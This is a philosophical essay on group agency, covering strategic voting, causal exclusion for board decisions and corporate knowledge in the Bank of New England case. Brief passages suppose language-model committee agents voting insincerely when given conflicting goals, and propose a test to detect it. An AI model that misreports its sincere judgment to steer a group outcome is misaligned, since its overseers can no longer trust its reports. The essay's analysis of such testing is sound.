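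Moen's further argument concerns truth. He and the realists he criticizes follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if we can best predict its behavior by assuming that its beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose a policy of cutting emissions, each for a different reason, and they know that the party will support the policy if it accepts three premises, one of which is about warming. Not knowing how the others will vote, they vote against all three premises to be safe. The party thus denies something that every member believes, although the evidence is plain and easy to get. Moen thinks that we can only make sense of this by looking at the members and their motives. A realist might answer that people also deny plain facts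 when they dislike what follows from them, and we still consider them agents. Moen would say that a person does not consist of agents who deliberately feed her false information. This difference bears on why the false belief arose, but less clearly on whose belief it is.

### What realists can answer

List and Pettit knew about strategic voting. Dietrich and List had proved that no acceptable rule for connected propositions makes it impossible. If a rule works for all combinations of views, always gives complete and consistent judgments, and never responds to a change of votes by moving in the opposite direction, then either one member is a dictator or some member could sometimes change the result by lying. But a member who could gain by lying may still prefer not to, so List and Pettit looked for ways to make members want to be honest.

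List and Pettit considered matching the procedure to what the members care about, for example by using the conclusion-based procedure for people who care about outcomes. Moen replies that the members are then honest only because they get what they want, and their preferences still determine the result. List and Pettit also suggested an ethos in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen objects that this works only if the members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and give it for honesty. They are unlikely to punish a lie when most of them like its result. He concedes, however, that if members simply preferred to be honest, the procedure would decide what the group believes, and understanding the group would require treating it as an agent.

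This concession matters because, according to Kang, List and Pettit claim only that group agents are logically possible, and leave open which actual groups meet the conditions. If so, Moen's argument would show that group agents are rarer than realists suppose, but not that they are impossible, which is a weaker conclusion than his title suggests. His argument is stronger as one about explanation, since a social scientist who assumed that committees vote sincerely would often be wrong about them.

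Realists can also point out that strategic voters respond to the procedure. Brown lies about the candidate's research only because the committee will draw its conclusion from the premises. His vote makes no sense without the procedure. Individualists can accept this, because they already count the procedure among the facts about what members do and accept. Whether the committee's decision causes anything that the members' votes do not is a separate question.

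### Committees of language models

Moen has to make assumptions about people's motives and knowledge. With a committee of language-model agents, an engineer can choose some of these. She can hide the agents' votes from one another and instruct each agent to report its judgment on every question sincerely, whatever follows from it. Hiding the votes would not be enough, since Moen's party members vote against everything because they don't know what the others will do. The instruction to be sincere matters more, because agents who follow it are the honest members whom Moen thought realists could not count on finding, and the procedure then decides what the committee concludes. On this point, a well-run committee of language models could be a better example of List and Pettit's group agent than a committee of professors.

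Agents do not always follow their instructions, though, and an agent's other instructions may conflict with sincerity. If an engineer has also told an agent to protect the department's budget, the agent has something like an outcome-oriented preference, whether or not it literally prefers anything. One could test for strategic voting by giving the same committee the same file many times and changing only the procedure announced in advance. This is hard to do with professors, because they remember the file. If the agents judge the candidate's research more harshly when they know that this judgment will decide tenure, they are not voting sincerely.

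Sincere agents would meet Moen's objection, but not the objection that realism is redundant. In a system like this, the procedure is a few lines of program, and the log contains every vote. An investigator can read the votes, apply the rule and state exactly why the committee reached its judgment, without calling the committee an agent. A computer could process in moments the ten years of minutes that made restatement so laborious for a human committee. This favors the skeptic wherever a fixed voting rule turns the agents' answers into a decision. Many systems of agents have no such rule and settle matters by exchanging messages until one of them acts. The log then contains every message but no formula for deriving the group's judgment from them, so the investigator has to work out from the messages what, if anything, the group decided.

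## A company board's decision as a cause distinct from its members' votes

An investigator who can work out a group's decision from its members' votes may still ask whether the decision caused anything that the votes did not. Suppose a company has five directors: Diaz, who chairs the board, Evans, Ford, Green and Hall. They vote simultaneously on whether to merge with a rival, so nobody can follow anybody else. The motion passes if at least three vote yes. The secretary counts the votes and announces the result. The company's officers carry out the merger if the motion passes and drop it if it fails. The board votes in favor, and the companies merge.

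"The companies merged because the board approved" is an ordinary holist explanation. A skeptic may answer that the five members' votes caused the merger and that the board's decision had no further effect.

### Kim's argument, for minds and for boards

The skeptic can borrow an argument from the philosophy of mind. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim directed it at nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them and that they nevertheless cause behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to their view. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give a simplified version. Applied to a monkey that intends to reach for a piece of fruit and then does so, it comes to this:

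1. The monkey's intention supervenes on a state of its neurons but is not identical to that state, because other neural states could have realized the same intention.
2. The neural state was causally sufficient for the reaching movement.
3. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. So the intention did not cause the movement.

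The third premise is the exclusion principle. Kim supports the sufficiency premise by claiming that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical effects always have sufficient physical causes.

The argument carries over to the board almost word for word:

1. The board's decision supervenes on the directors' votes, given the company's rules, but is not identical to any particular list of votes. Five directors can vote in 32 ways, and 16 of these amount to approval.
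2. The votes that the directors actually cast were causally sufficient for the merger, given the rules and officers who follow them.
3. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. So the board's decision did not cause the merger.

The causal exclusion argument, applied to groups, holds that if lower-level facts are enough to cause an effect, a higher-level fact is not also a cause of it. A skeptic who uses this argument can accept that the board made a decision, and even that the decision was not identical to the votes, while denying only that it caused anything. The argument may prove too much, since votes supervene on events in nerves and muscles and would be ruled out as causes in the same way. But it is a serious challenge to anyone who accepts supervenience and still wants to explain the merger by the decision.

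Kim's principle makes an exception for events with two sufficient causes, such as a death when two members of a firing squad hit the heart at once. This exception does not cover the merger. List and Menzies point out that the two marksmen are independent of each other, so either could have fired without the other. The directors, however, could not have voted as they did, under the same rules, without the board approving the merger.

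### Programming for an effect

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had an earlier answer, which concedes part of Kim's point. They distinguished between producing an effect and programming for it. Suppose that water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. One molecule, or a small group of them, broke the glass by striking a weak spot. But the high temperature made it all but certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough, and if this one had missed, another would soon have broken it. Jackson and Pettit would say that the temperature programmed for the crack and the molecule produced it. They had in mind a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen even though the machine's circuits carry out every step.

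In the same way, the board's approval programs for the merger. There were enough votes for the secretary to announce that the motion had passed, whichever directors supplied the majority. Knowing this adds information that is not in the list of votes, as in Jackson and Pettit's example of crime and unemployment. This answer protects holist explanations but gives the decision a secondary role. A skeptic can accept all of it and still say that the votes caused the merger, while the decision is only informative.

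### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies wanted more for higher-level causes, and thought that Kim's argument looks strong only because it treats a sufficient condition as a cause. On their account, a cause is a difference-maker: a factor with which the effect occurs and without which it would not have occurred. F is a difference-maker for G if and only if two conditions hold:

- The presence condition: in every relevantly similar situation with F, G is present too.
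- The absence condition: in every relevantly similar situation without F, G is absent too.

Their example of a drug shows how the conditions work together. A patient can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 milligrams, and recovers on any dose of at least 150. He takes 150 and recovers. "He took more than 50" is too vague to meet the presence condition, because a similar patient on 100 would have stayed ill. "He took exactly 150" is too specific to meet the absence condition, because a similar patient on 200 would also have recovered. "He took at least 150" meets both conditions.

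Kim's sufficient condition is often too specific. List and Menzies illustrate this with a case from the philosopher James Woodward, about experiments by Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech. Andersen's group recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for a target, and wrote a program that used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The program was right 67.5% of the time. Many different firing sequences give the same average. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence, the monkey would still have had the same intention and reached for the same target. The exact sequence therefore fails the absence condition, while the intention passes both conditions.

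Kim would not accept this as a refutation, because by causation he meant production, a relation stronger than any dependence. List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account he relied on, explained what production is. If it just means that the effect reliably follows, then a man's contraceptive pills produce his not getting pregnant. This reply is less convincing for boards than for brains, because in a company one can follow the production of a merger step by step, from raised hands to the secretary's count, the lawyers' drafts and the officers' signatures, with a person acting at each step. Someone who reserves the word "cause" for these steps can accept that the board's decision programs for the merger without causing it.

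But the steps also show why the merger depends on the decision and not on the details of the vote. The secretary tells the officers only that the motion has passed, so their conduct can't vary with who voted for it.

### When a decision excludes the votes

To decide which situations are relevantly similar, List and Menzies use David Lewis's method of ranking possible situations by how closely they resemble the actual one. The presence condition concerns the closest situations with F, and the absence condition concerns the closest situations without it. Lewis counts the actual situation as closer to itself than any other is, so the presence condition is automatically true whenever F and G are both actually present. List and Menzies instead allow other situations to count as equally close, so for F to cause G, G must also be present in any of those situations that have F.

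They can then say exactly when a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one. Let M be a higher-level property that causes an effect B, and let N be the lower-level property that actually realizes M. The causal relation between M and B is realization-insensitive if B is present in at least one of the closest situations without N in which M is still present. It is realization-sensitive if B is absent in all of them.

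If M makes a difference to B, then N always passes the presence condition, because the closest situations with N are among the closest situations with M. So N can fail only the absence condition, and it fails if B still happens in one of the closest situations without N. M must be present in that situation in some other form, because M causes B and so B does not happen in the closest situations where M is also missing. This is what realization-insensitivity requires. List and Menzies conclude that a higher-level cause excludes the lower-level property that realizes it if and only if the higher-level relation is realization-insensitive, which they call downwards exclusion. Kim's principle, which skeptics use to deny that higher-level properties are causes, can therefore also be used to deny that lower-level properties are.

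Exclusion can also go upwards. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a crimson one. The redness made the difference to whether it pecked. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson things, the crimson would have made the difference, not the redness.

Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, distinguishes two easily confused exclusion principles. On the first, a sufficient condition at the lower level rules out any cause at the higher level. On the second, an effect cannot have a cause at both levels. List and Menzies think that the first principle is false, and that the second is true of some systems and false of others. If they are right, we have to look at how the company works, not just at the concept of causation, to tell whether a board's decision has effects that the votes do not have.

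### Three votes

Whether the board's decision counts as a cause distinct from its members' votes depends on how one compares situations. Here, the company's rules and the officers' obedience stay fixed, and a situation is closer to the actual one when fewer directors vote differently in it. Under Lewis's strict rule, only situations with the actual list of votes are closest. Under the loose rule, which List and Menzies's account permits, situations in which a single director votes differently are as close as the actual one.

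Diaz, Evans, Ford and Green vote yes, Hall votes no, and the merger goes ahead. If any one of the five had voted differently, there would still have been at least three yes votes. So no single vote passes the absence condition, and neither does the exact list of five votes, since the merger would still have gone ahead if one vote on it had changed. The board's decision passes both conditions. In all the closest situations where the board approves the merger, the companies merge. For the board not to approve it, at least two directors must change their votes from yes to no, and then the companies don't merge. These results are the same under both rules, and the relation between the decision and the merger is realization-insensitive.

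The example shows only that no single vote made the difference to the merger, not that no director's vote helped cause it. The merger needed three yes votes and got four, and List and Menzies expressly set aside systems with surplus causes of this sort. If no vote helped cause the merger, Diaz could excuse herself by pointing to the other three who voted yes, and each of them could do the same.

In a vote of three to two, Diaz, Evans and Ford vote for the merger, and Green and Hall vote against it. If just one of the three had voted no, the merger would have failed, so each yes vote passes the absence condition. Under the strict rule, each also passes the presence condition, so each made a difference alongside the board's decision. The loose rule also covers the case where Diaz votes yes but Evans votes no. The merger fails in that case, so Diaz's vote fails the presence condition.

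The exact list of five votes still made no difference, since the merger would also have gone ahead if Hall had joined the majority. But the fact that Diaz, Evans and Ford all voted yes guarantees approval and meets both conditions under either rule. The board's decision also meets both conditions. The merger therefore has a cause at both the individual and the group level, and neither excludes the other. List and Menzies say that even the revised exclusion principle is false for systems of this kind.

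Suppose the vote is again four to one, but Diaz, the chair, casts the only no. The company publishes the votes and its shares fall, because investors trust Diaz and sell when, and only when, her board approves a merger that she alone opposes. If she had voted yes, the board would have approved the merger unanimously and the shares would have held. They would also have held if Evans had joined her in voting no, because investors would have seen an ordinary split. So the exact list of votes made the difference to the share price. Under the loose rule, the decision did not, because the shares hold in a situation that is just as close and has the same decision. This is a case of upwards exclusion, like Yablo's pigeon that pecks only at crimson.

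Under the strict rule, the verdict changes, and the board's decision did make a difference to the fall in the shares. The presence condition is now met automatically, because the board approved the merger and the shares fell. The decision also meets the absence condition, because the shares would not have fallen if the board had rejected the merger.

| | The board's decision | One director's vote | The exact list of votes |
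|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, four to one | Makes a difference | Makes none | Makes none |
| Merger, three to two | Makes a difference | Each yes vote does, under the strict rule only | Makes none |
| Fall in shares, chair alone | Makes a difference under the strict rule only | Each vote does, under the strict rule only | Makes a difference |

Most people would probably say that each yes vote mattered in the close vote and that the decision as such did not bring down the shares. The strict rule yields the first verdict and the loose rule yields the second, but neither yields both. List and Menzies can reply that the right comparison depends on context. A shareholder who wants to know whether Diaz's vote mattered holds the other votes fixed, while an analyst who wants to know how approvals affect share prices has to let the votes vary.

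They also cite Woodward's observation that people are reluctant to call something a cause if its effect depends on many accidents. In one of Lewis's examples, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The disappointed rival moves to another city, marries there and has children, and one of her descendants eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say that the letter caused the death. The effect of a yes vote in a three-to-two decision depends on far fewer accidents, but it still depends on exactly two of the other four directors voting yes.

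List and Menzies suggest that the special sciences, such as psychology, typically require higher-level causal relations to hold despite changes in how lower-level states realize them. If so, downwards exclusion is common. But a skeptic can object that a convention about which differences to ignore should not settle what causes what. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with them that Kim relied on a tendentious idea of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on the distinction between realization-sensitive and realization-insensitive properties. The close vote gives his complaint some support. The decision excludes the exact list of five votes as a cause, but not the fact that three named directors voted yes, which also guarantees approval. Whether the relation counts as insensitive depends on which facts about the directors one treats as the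 realizer.

### Changing a decision without changing the votes

On Woodward's own interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X, which means changing X without also affecting Y by some other route. Michael Baumgartner objected that, taken strictly, this brings the exclusion argument back. Nobody can change a mental state without changing the brain state on which it supervenes, and the brain state affects behavior by its own route. Likewise, nobody can reverse the board's decision while every vote and the voting rule stay the same. Woodward answered that experimenters hold other factors fixed to rule out rival causes that could vary independently, and that it makes no sense to hold fixed something whose change is part of the change they want to study. Baumgartner replied that no experiment could then distinguish a decision that causes the merger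 from one that only accompanies the votes that do. He is right about experiments that change the decision, but an experimenter who could rearrange the votes while keeping the decision the same could see whether the merger still goes ahead. That would show whether the merger varies with the decision or with the particular votes. The philosopher Helen Beebee thinks that some defense of higher-level causes along these lines succeeds, and she considers Woodward's the most likely to.

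### Which political explanations need groups

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, apply the same idea to the dispute between individualists and holists. They argue that political scientists need holist explanations when a social regularity is robust to changes in its individual-level realization, and that individualist explanations are enough when it is not. In *Causation and causal explanation*, List describes this defense of holism as similar in structure to his work with Menzies.

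They take their examples from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. To apply their criterion to ethnic conflict, suppose violence tends to break out between two groups where the state is too weak to protect either. If it would have broken out under many different leaders, no matter who struck first, an account of who struck first leaves out the property that mattered, which is the state's weakness. If instead the violence depended on one leader's speech, and would not have followed had a rival held his post, the explanation has to mention that leader. Either kind of explanation can be right, depending on the conflict.

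This division of labor is useful, and it concedes a lot to individualists. A political scientist who treats states or parties as the real causes of a large event has to show that the outcome would have occurred despite changes among the people involved. The size of the event is not enough. But Watkins's demand for rock-bottom explanations looks too strong, since an explanation that named every participant in a robust conflict would include mostly facts that made no difference.

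### "At least three voted yes"

The individualist can accept all of these verdicts and still reply that "at least three of the five directors voted yes" is a fact about individuals. It names nobody, but Watkins had always allowed explanations in terms of anonymous individuals. It passes the presence and absence conditions whenever the decision does, and it likewise does not depend on who the three were. List and Menzies's formal definitions represent a property by the set of possible situations in which it is present. As long as the company's rules stay fixed, the board approves in exactly those situations in which at least three directors vote yes, so under these definitions the decision and the majority are the same property.

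If so, the argument shows only that a coarse description of the votes explains the merger better than a fine one, not that the coarse description must be about a group agent.

The realist can respond by letting the rules vary. Suppose the company could have required four yes votes for a merger. With only three, there would have been a majority but no approval, and the officers would have dropped the merger. If such situations count as relevantly similar, "at least three voted yes" fails the presence condition, while "the board approved" still passes it. The individualist can amend her description to "as many directors voted yes as the rule they accept requires". This is longer but still easy to state, and she was always entitled to mention roles and rules.

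A board may decide by written consent without meeting, hand the decision to a committee of two, or let a motion pass if nobody objects within a week. The officers would carry out the merger in each case. An individualist who wants to cover all these cases has to keep adding clauses, and the procedures they describe share only the fact that the company treats each one as settling the matter. The holist therefore has a good case that "the board approved" belongs in the explanation of the merger.

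But approval need not be an attitude. Suppose the company's rules settle mergers by lot. An official draws a ball from an urn of a hundred, half of them white, and the officers carry out the merger if the ball is white. The ball's whiteness makes the difference to the merger, and the relation is realization-insensitive because any other white ball would have had the same effect. Yet nobody would say the urn intends the merger. In both cases, List and Menzies's conditions pick out a state on which the outcome depends.

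To show that the board *wanted* the merger, a realist needs evidence about more than one vote. If the board wanted the company to grow by buying rivals, it would have looked for another target had a regulator blocked this merger, and it would have kept looking after Hall retired and someone else took his seat. A lasting attitude would explain this persistence, which a count of yes votes on one afternoon does not cover. The individualist could answer that whoever sits on this board favors growth, because the shareholders choose directors who do. If that is why the board persists, she has restated its aim in terms of individuals, and realism about the board is redundant again. But if the directors keep pursuing growth because they hold one another to the board's earlier decisions, her restatement needs the history of those decisions, and the two sides are again arguing about what can "readily"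 be restated.

### What a record of the votes adds

Suppose the directors had voted by secret ballot and the secretary had announced only that the motion passed. Nobody outside the count could tell a four-to-one vote from a three-to-two vote, so nobody could say whether Evans's yes made a difference. A record of every vote would show which case it was. Together with the company's rules, it would also let an investigator work out what would have happened to the merger under each of the 32 possible lists of votes. But in the four-to-one case, the decision made the difference and Evans's vote did not, whether or not anybody wrote the votes down, because that depends on what would have happened if the directors had voted differently. To reach a verdict about the shares, the investigator would also need to know how investors would have reacted to votes that nobody cast.

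Recording votes can still change what causes what if other people see the record in time to act on it. The shares fell because investors could read that Diaz stood alone. Under a secret ballot, they would have known only that the board had approved, so the share price could have responded only to the decision. The same holds for a board of language-model agents. If the agents read one another's votes while they work, each vote can have effects that do not pass through the group's decision. A log that engineers read only after the work is finished can help them find out what made the difference, but it cannot have affected the outcome.

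## A bank prosecuted for what its employees knew between them

Courts sometimes have to decide what a company knows, which is not formally announced like the result of a board vote. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), three First Circuit judges upheld a bank's criminal conviction after the trial judge had told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew.

### The withdrawals and the missing reports

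US Treasury regulations required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at the bank's Prudential Branch, handed a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single sum of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that the rule did not clearly cover withdrawals made with several small checks. The judges disagreed, because the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, however many checks the customer used.

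Failing to file was a crime only if the bank did it willfully, meaning that it knew of the requirement and specifically intended to break the law. The head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew how McDonough withdrew his money and that the bank had to file reports. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and that Murphy once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". Others at the bank suspected that he was a bookmaker. A project coordinator had sent branch managers and head tellers a memo about customers whose transactions came to more than $10,000 in one day, and an auditor had discussed the reporting requirement with Murphy and Orlandella.

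The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew of the requirement if any one employee had learned of it on the job, or if several employees each knew a part and the parts amounted to the whole, because the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". She treated willfulness separately. The jury could find it if an employee willfully failed to file, or if the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference", which the jurors were to judge by its policies, its staff training and whether it checked that staff complied.

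The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted both head tellers of aiding and abetting. On appeal, the bank objected that the instruction about pooled knowledge let the jury convict it for nothing worse than poor internal communication. The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". Large companies divide knowledge among their employees along with the work, and without such a rule a company could plead innocence because no single employee had combined the information.

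Despite the acquittals, the evidence suggests that individual employees knew what the bank knew. By Wong's account, both she and Murphy knew that the withdrawals were reportable. Jurors do not have to give reasons, and they may have believed that the head tellers had the relevant knowledge but doubted that the tellers had helped to commit a crime. So the court approved a doctrine that it hardly needed on these facts.

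In a simpler, invented case, one teller knows only that the bank must report cash withdrawals above $10,000. Another knows only that cash handed over at one time counts as a single withdrawal, however many checks the customer presents. They never discuss it, and nobody at the bank works out that withdrawals like McDonough's are reportable. The bank would still count as knowing this under the judge's instruction, but not without it.

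### Why courts add up knowledge but not intent

Later courts have been wary of this result. The D.C. Circuit (2010) considered it in a civil case against SAIC, a company that had advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials while working for businesses with a stake in the outcome. The government said SAIC had knowingly made false claims for payment by hiding these conflicts of interest. The trial judge told the jurors to treat everything the employees knew as "one collective pool of information", and they found against the company.

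The appeals court threw out the verdict on the false claims because that instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. In an earlier case against Air France, the court had held that careless acts by several employees do not add up to a wrongful corporate intent.

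The D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for not following the Boston ruling. The first was that proof of intent in the bank's case had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. This is not quite accurate, because the jury could also have relied on the bank's flagrant indifference. The second, better reason was that the law on false claims already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't escape liability by arranging its work to keep anyone from learning too much.

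Courts have set similar limits in securities fraud, where investors must show that a company meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. According to Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements* (2020), the Second Circuit held that employees who knew of misconduct must have some connection to the company's false statements. In a 2026 trial of Exxon Mobil, a Texas judge told the jurors that a company has the required state of mind only if "a single corporate official" has it. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) presents this instruction as important to Exxon's victory. But Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026) reports that the jurors found the investors had not proved any misrepresentation, so they may not have needed to consider what Exxon's officials knew.

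These are all civil cases from other courts, and they leave the First Circuit's ruling on criminal liability standing. There is also a good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently. Anyone who combines what the two tellers know can derive the conclusion that neither of them drew, but two innocent intentions do not combine into a guilty one. Nobody at the divided bank decided to hide anything, and no such decision follows from what the employees did intend.

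### Five readings of one sentence

Here, "the bank knew" is short for "the bank knew that withdrawals like McDonough's were reportable". Philosophers interpret such sentences in at least five ways.

| Reading | What the sentence means | True of the Bank of New England? | True of the divided bank? | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Most employees knew | Probably not | No | An employee chosen at random probably knew |
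| Paraphrase | Certain employees, with certain jobs, knew certain things | Yes | Depends on the paraphrase | Only facts about those employees |
| Eliminativist | The bank had a state of mind | No | No | Nothing |
| Fictionalist | The same, but speakers need not assert it literally | Only within the fiction | Only within the fiction | Whatever the practice attaches to it, such as a fine |
| Realist | The bank held this information in a form that could guide its conduct | Arguably | No | How the bank will tend to act, even with new staff |

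The summative reading comes from the British philosopher Anthony Quinton. Moen (2023) reports in *Groups as fictional agents* that Quinton thought ascribing a mental state to a group was an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. This fits "the crowd was angry" better than it fits "the bank knew". Most of the bank's employees had probably never heard of McDonough, and a prosecutor would not care whether they had. The reading is more plausible if it covers only the tellers who served him, but then someone has to explain why those employees count, and the explanation will mention their jobs.

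Defenders of paraphrase can mention people's jobs from the start. The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig has done the most to work out this approach, translating sentences about what groups and institutions do into sentences about what individuals do in their roles. The trial judge, in effect, offered the jury two such translations, "at least one employee knew" and "several employees each knew a part". Only the second makes the sentence true of the divided bank. An individualist can therefore accept the pooling of knowledge without believing in a corporate mind. But the right paraphrase seems to vary from court to court. The Texas judge's version would make the sentence false of the divided bank. A defender can reply that lawyers define many words differently for different purposes, but that makes it hard to claim that the paraphrase gives what the sentence meant all along.

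An eliminativist would drop the sentence and ask legislators to state which employees' knowledge makes a bank liable. This would change little in the courtroom, because the judge already had to explain the sentence to the jury in roughly those terms.

Realists' own theory does not support the First Circuit's ruling, though they might be expected to welcome it. On List and Pettit's functionalist view, a belief has to help guide the system that holds it. A realist should say that the divided bank did not know, because it had no procedure like the tenure committee's for combining what its members contributed. The information stayed with two tellers and did not guide what the bank did.

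The real bank is a better candidate. Its memo and its manual put the rule where tellers could use it, and a new head teller would have inherited both. The bank could know the rule despite failing to follow it 31 times, since people also ignore rules they know. The judge's instruction on flagrant indifference comes closest to the realist's idea of a group's state of mind, because it directed the jurors to the bank's policies, training and checks. An individualist would add that managers wrote the policies and decided how much to check.

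### Hobbes's authorized representative

Thomas Hobbes had a different answer to the question of whose states count. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that a crowd of people becomes one person when each of them authorizes the same representative to speak and act for all. The representative's words and actions then count as theirs. The representative may be a single ruler or an assembly, in which case the majority speaks for the whole assembly. Hobbes called such groups persons "by fiction" because they can speak only through their representatives.

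Hobbes was writing about speech and action, but his view extends easily to knowledge. The bank had given head tellers and branch managers the main responsibility for reports, so it knew what they knew about them. On this view, the Bank of New England knew, but the divided bank did not. The instruction in the Exxon trial is also close to Hobbes's view, because it directed the jurors to the officials who made or approved a statement or supplied information for it.

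Pettit calls this view redundant when one person represents the group. It lets us say that the group has attitudes, but anyone who knows the representative's attitudes, and knows that the members authorized him, can already work out the group's. Pettit also thinks that Hobbes was wrong about assemblies, because majorities can contradict themselves, as they do on the tenure committee, so the view needs repair when many people represent the group.

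### Moen's case for fiction

Moen argues that group agency can be no more than a useful fiction. He starts from Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behavior. List and Pettit accept this principle and think that groups with the tenure committee's problem still count as agents under it. Moen grants their theorem but denies that it shows the group has control. He argues that the members keep control, partly by voting strategically and partly by deciding what the group votes on.

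The tenure committee example shows how controlling the agenda can change the outcome. Suppose Brown, who thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, decides which questions the committee votes on. If he asks only whether she should get tenure, the committee turns her down. If he also asks about her research and teaching, and lets those answers decide the matter, she gets tenure. Moen supposes that Brown cares most about the decision in the first case, and about having the committee endorse his view of her research in the second. Either way, Moen thinks Brown's aims explain the outcome without a group mind.

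Without independent evidence of what Brown wants, no result could count against this explanation, because Moen can credit Brown with a preference that fits whatever the committee decides. The argument also applies poorly to the bank. It fits Murphy's decision to protect a good customer well, but nobody set an agenda for what the bank would know, and at the divided bank nobody knew enough to control anything. Moen is more convincing when he rejects List and Pettit's frequent comparison of people in a group to neurons in a brain. Unlike neurons, people in committees anticipate what the group will conclude and adjust their contributions to change it.

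Moen borrows from Pettit three ways the fiction might be useful, all of which Pettit rejects. It can save words, as when a journalist writes that a party "holds" a view. It can make collective action seem significant and legitimate, and Pettit places Hobbes in this category. It can also help explain and predict behavior, as when scholars of international relations model two governments as agents that each "want" to cut defense spending if the other does.

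### What speakers mean and how they ought to speak

Fictionalism about any subject can take two forms. Hermeneutic fictionalists make a claim about what speakers already mean. They hold that a prosecutor who says the bank knew is not asserting that the bank has a mind, just as a demographer who says the average family has 1.9 children is not asserting that some family has 1.9 children. Revolutionary fictionalists recommend that speakers keep using such sentences without believing them, even if they have meant them literally until now.

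The bank's case offers mixed evidence about usage, which bears on the first claim. The trial judge told the jury that the bank "is deemed to know", a phrase lawyers use when they treat something as true for a purpose. But the appeals judges wrote that the pooled information "constitutes" the corporation's knowledge, which sounds literal. The bank's lawyers argued over whether a corporation really has a piece of information when two of its parts have half each. That also suggests a literal reading, since nobody argues that way about the average family.

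Moen's arguments are about who controls a group's decisions, so they can't show what prosecutors mean and at most support the recommendation. But he also writes that the agency we ascribe to a group in fact refers to its members, which is a claim about meaning. If he were right, "the bank knew" would be an indirect way of saying something true about Murphy and Wong, not a fiction. Moen would do better to defend only the recommendation.

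### A fiction that predicts and punishes

Pettit objects to treating group agency as a fiction that helps us predict what groups do. Drawing on Dennett's account of agents, he argues that if the predictions succeed, the group really is an agent. On this view, a company that reliably acts on its stated beliefs, keeps its commitments and responds to incentives is as much an agent as anyone. Courts do more than predict what companies will do, since they fined the bank for what it "knew".

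The fictionalist can answer that successful prediction shows there is a pattern, but not what kind of thing produces it. Sailors have long navigated well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere. Astronomers know this because they have a better account, which also explains why the sphere works as well as it does. Moen claims the same advantage for explanations in terms of a group's members. They explain why the group is usually predictable and also cover the cases in which it is not, such as the party that denies what all its members believe.

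This reply depends on having an explanation in terms of members that is at least as good as one that cites the group's beliefs. If such an explanation were always available, it would make sense to call those beliefs a fiction. Where nobody can produce one, the fictionalist is only promising it, and the realist can fairly ask what the word "fiction" adds.

Punishment is easier for the fictionalist to explain. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez thinks only individual people literally have intentions, while others have them only "as if". He distinguishes two ways of speaking like this. We may be describing a group by analogy with a person, or we may be declaring that people are to deal with the group as though it had intentions, which is common in law. Such a declaration can have real effects without being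 a discovery about the group. When a court deems the bank to know something, the bank is fined because of a rule, and people can defend that rule because it gives banks a reason to train their tellers.

A drawback of fictionalism is that the fictionalist can't say the bank deserved its fine, except in the sense that someone in it did. A realist can say so, but only if the bank really knew, and on the functionalist view a bank doesn't know something when its employees each hold only a separate piece of it. If courts are to punish such a bank, the fictionalist can justify the punishment more easily than the realist, but only by the good it does.

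### Legal agency and groups of AI agents

Fourie's own concern is AI. He separates legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, which involves intentions and inner motives. He argues that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it is far from being a moral agent. He classifies the legal agency of a single AI system as individual and non-human, and calls it controversial. His standard example of collective, non-human legal agency is the corporation, whose legal agency he calls conventional. A team of language-model agents could fit either category, depending on whether it is counted as one system or many. Fourie also cites List's view that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware", which would allow a realist reading of such a team.

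Suppose a bank replaces its tellers with a team of these agents. One agent's instructions contain the reporting rule, another pays out the cash, and a manual sits in a shared folder. The team files no report. An engineer with a complete log can count the agents that had the rule in their input, which settles the summative reading. She can also list what each agent had received, which gives the paraphrase. The log also shows her whether the rule and the withdrawal ever reached the same agent, which a jury had to infer from testimony when the tellers were human.

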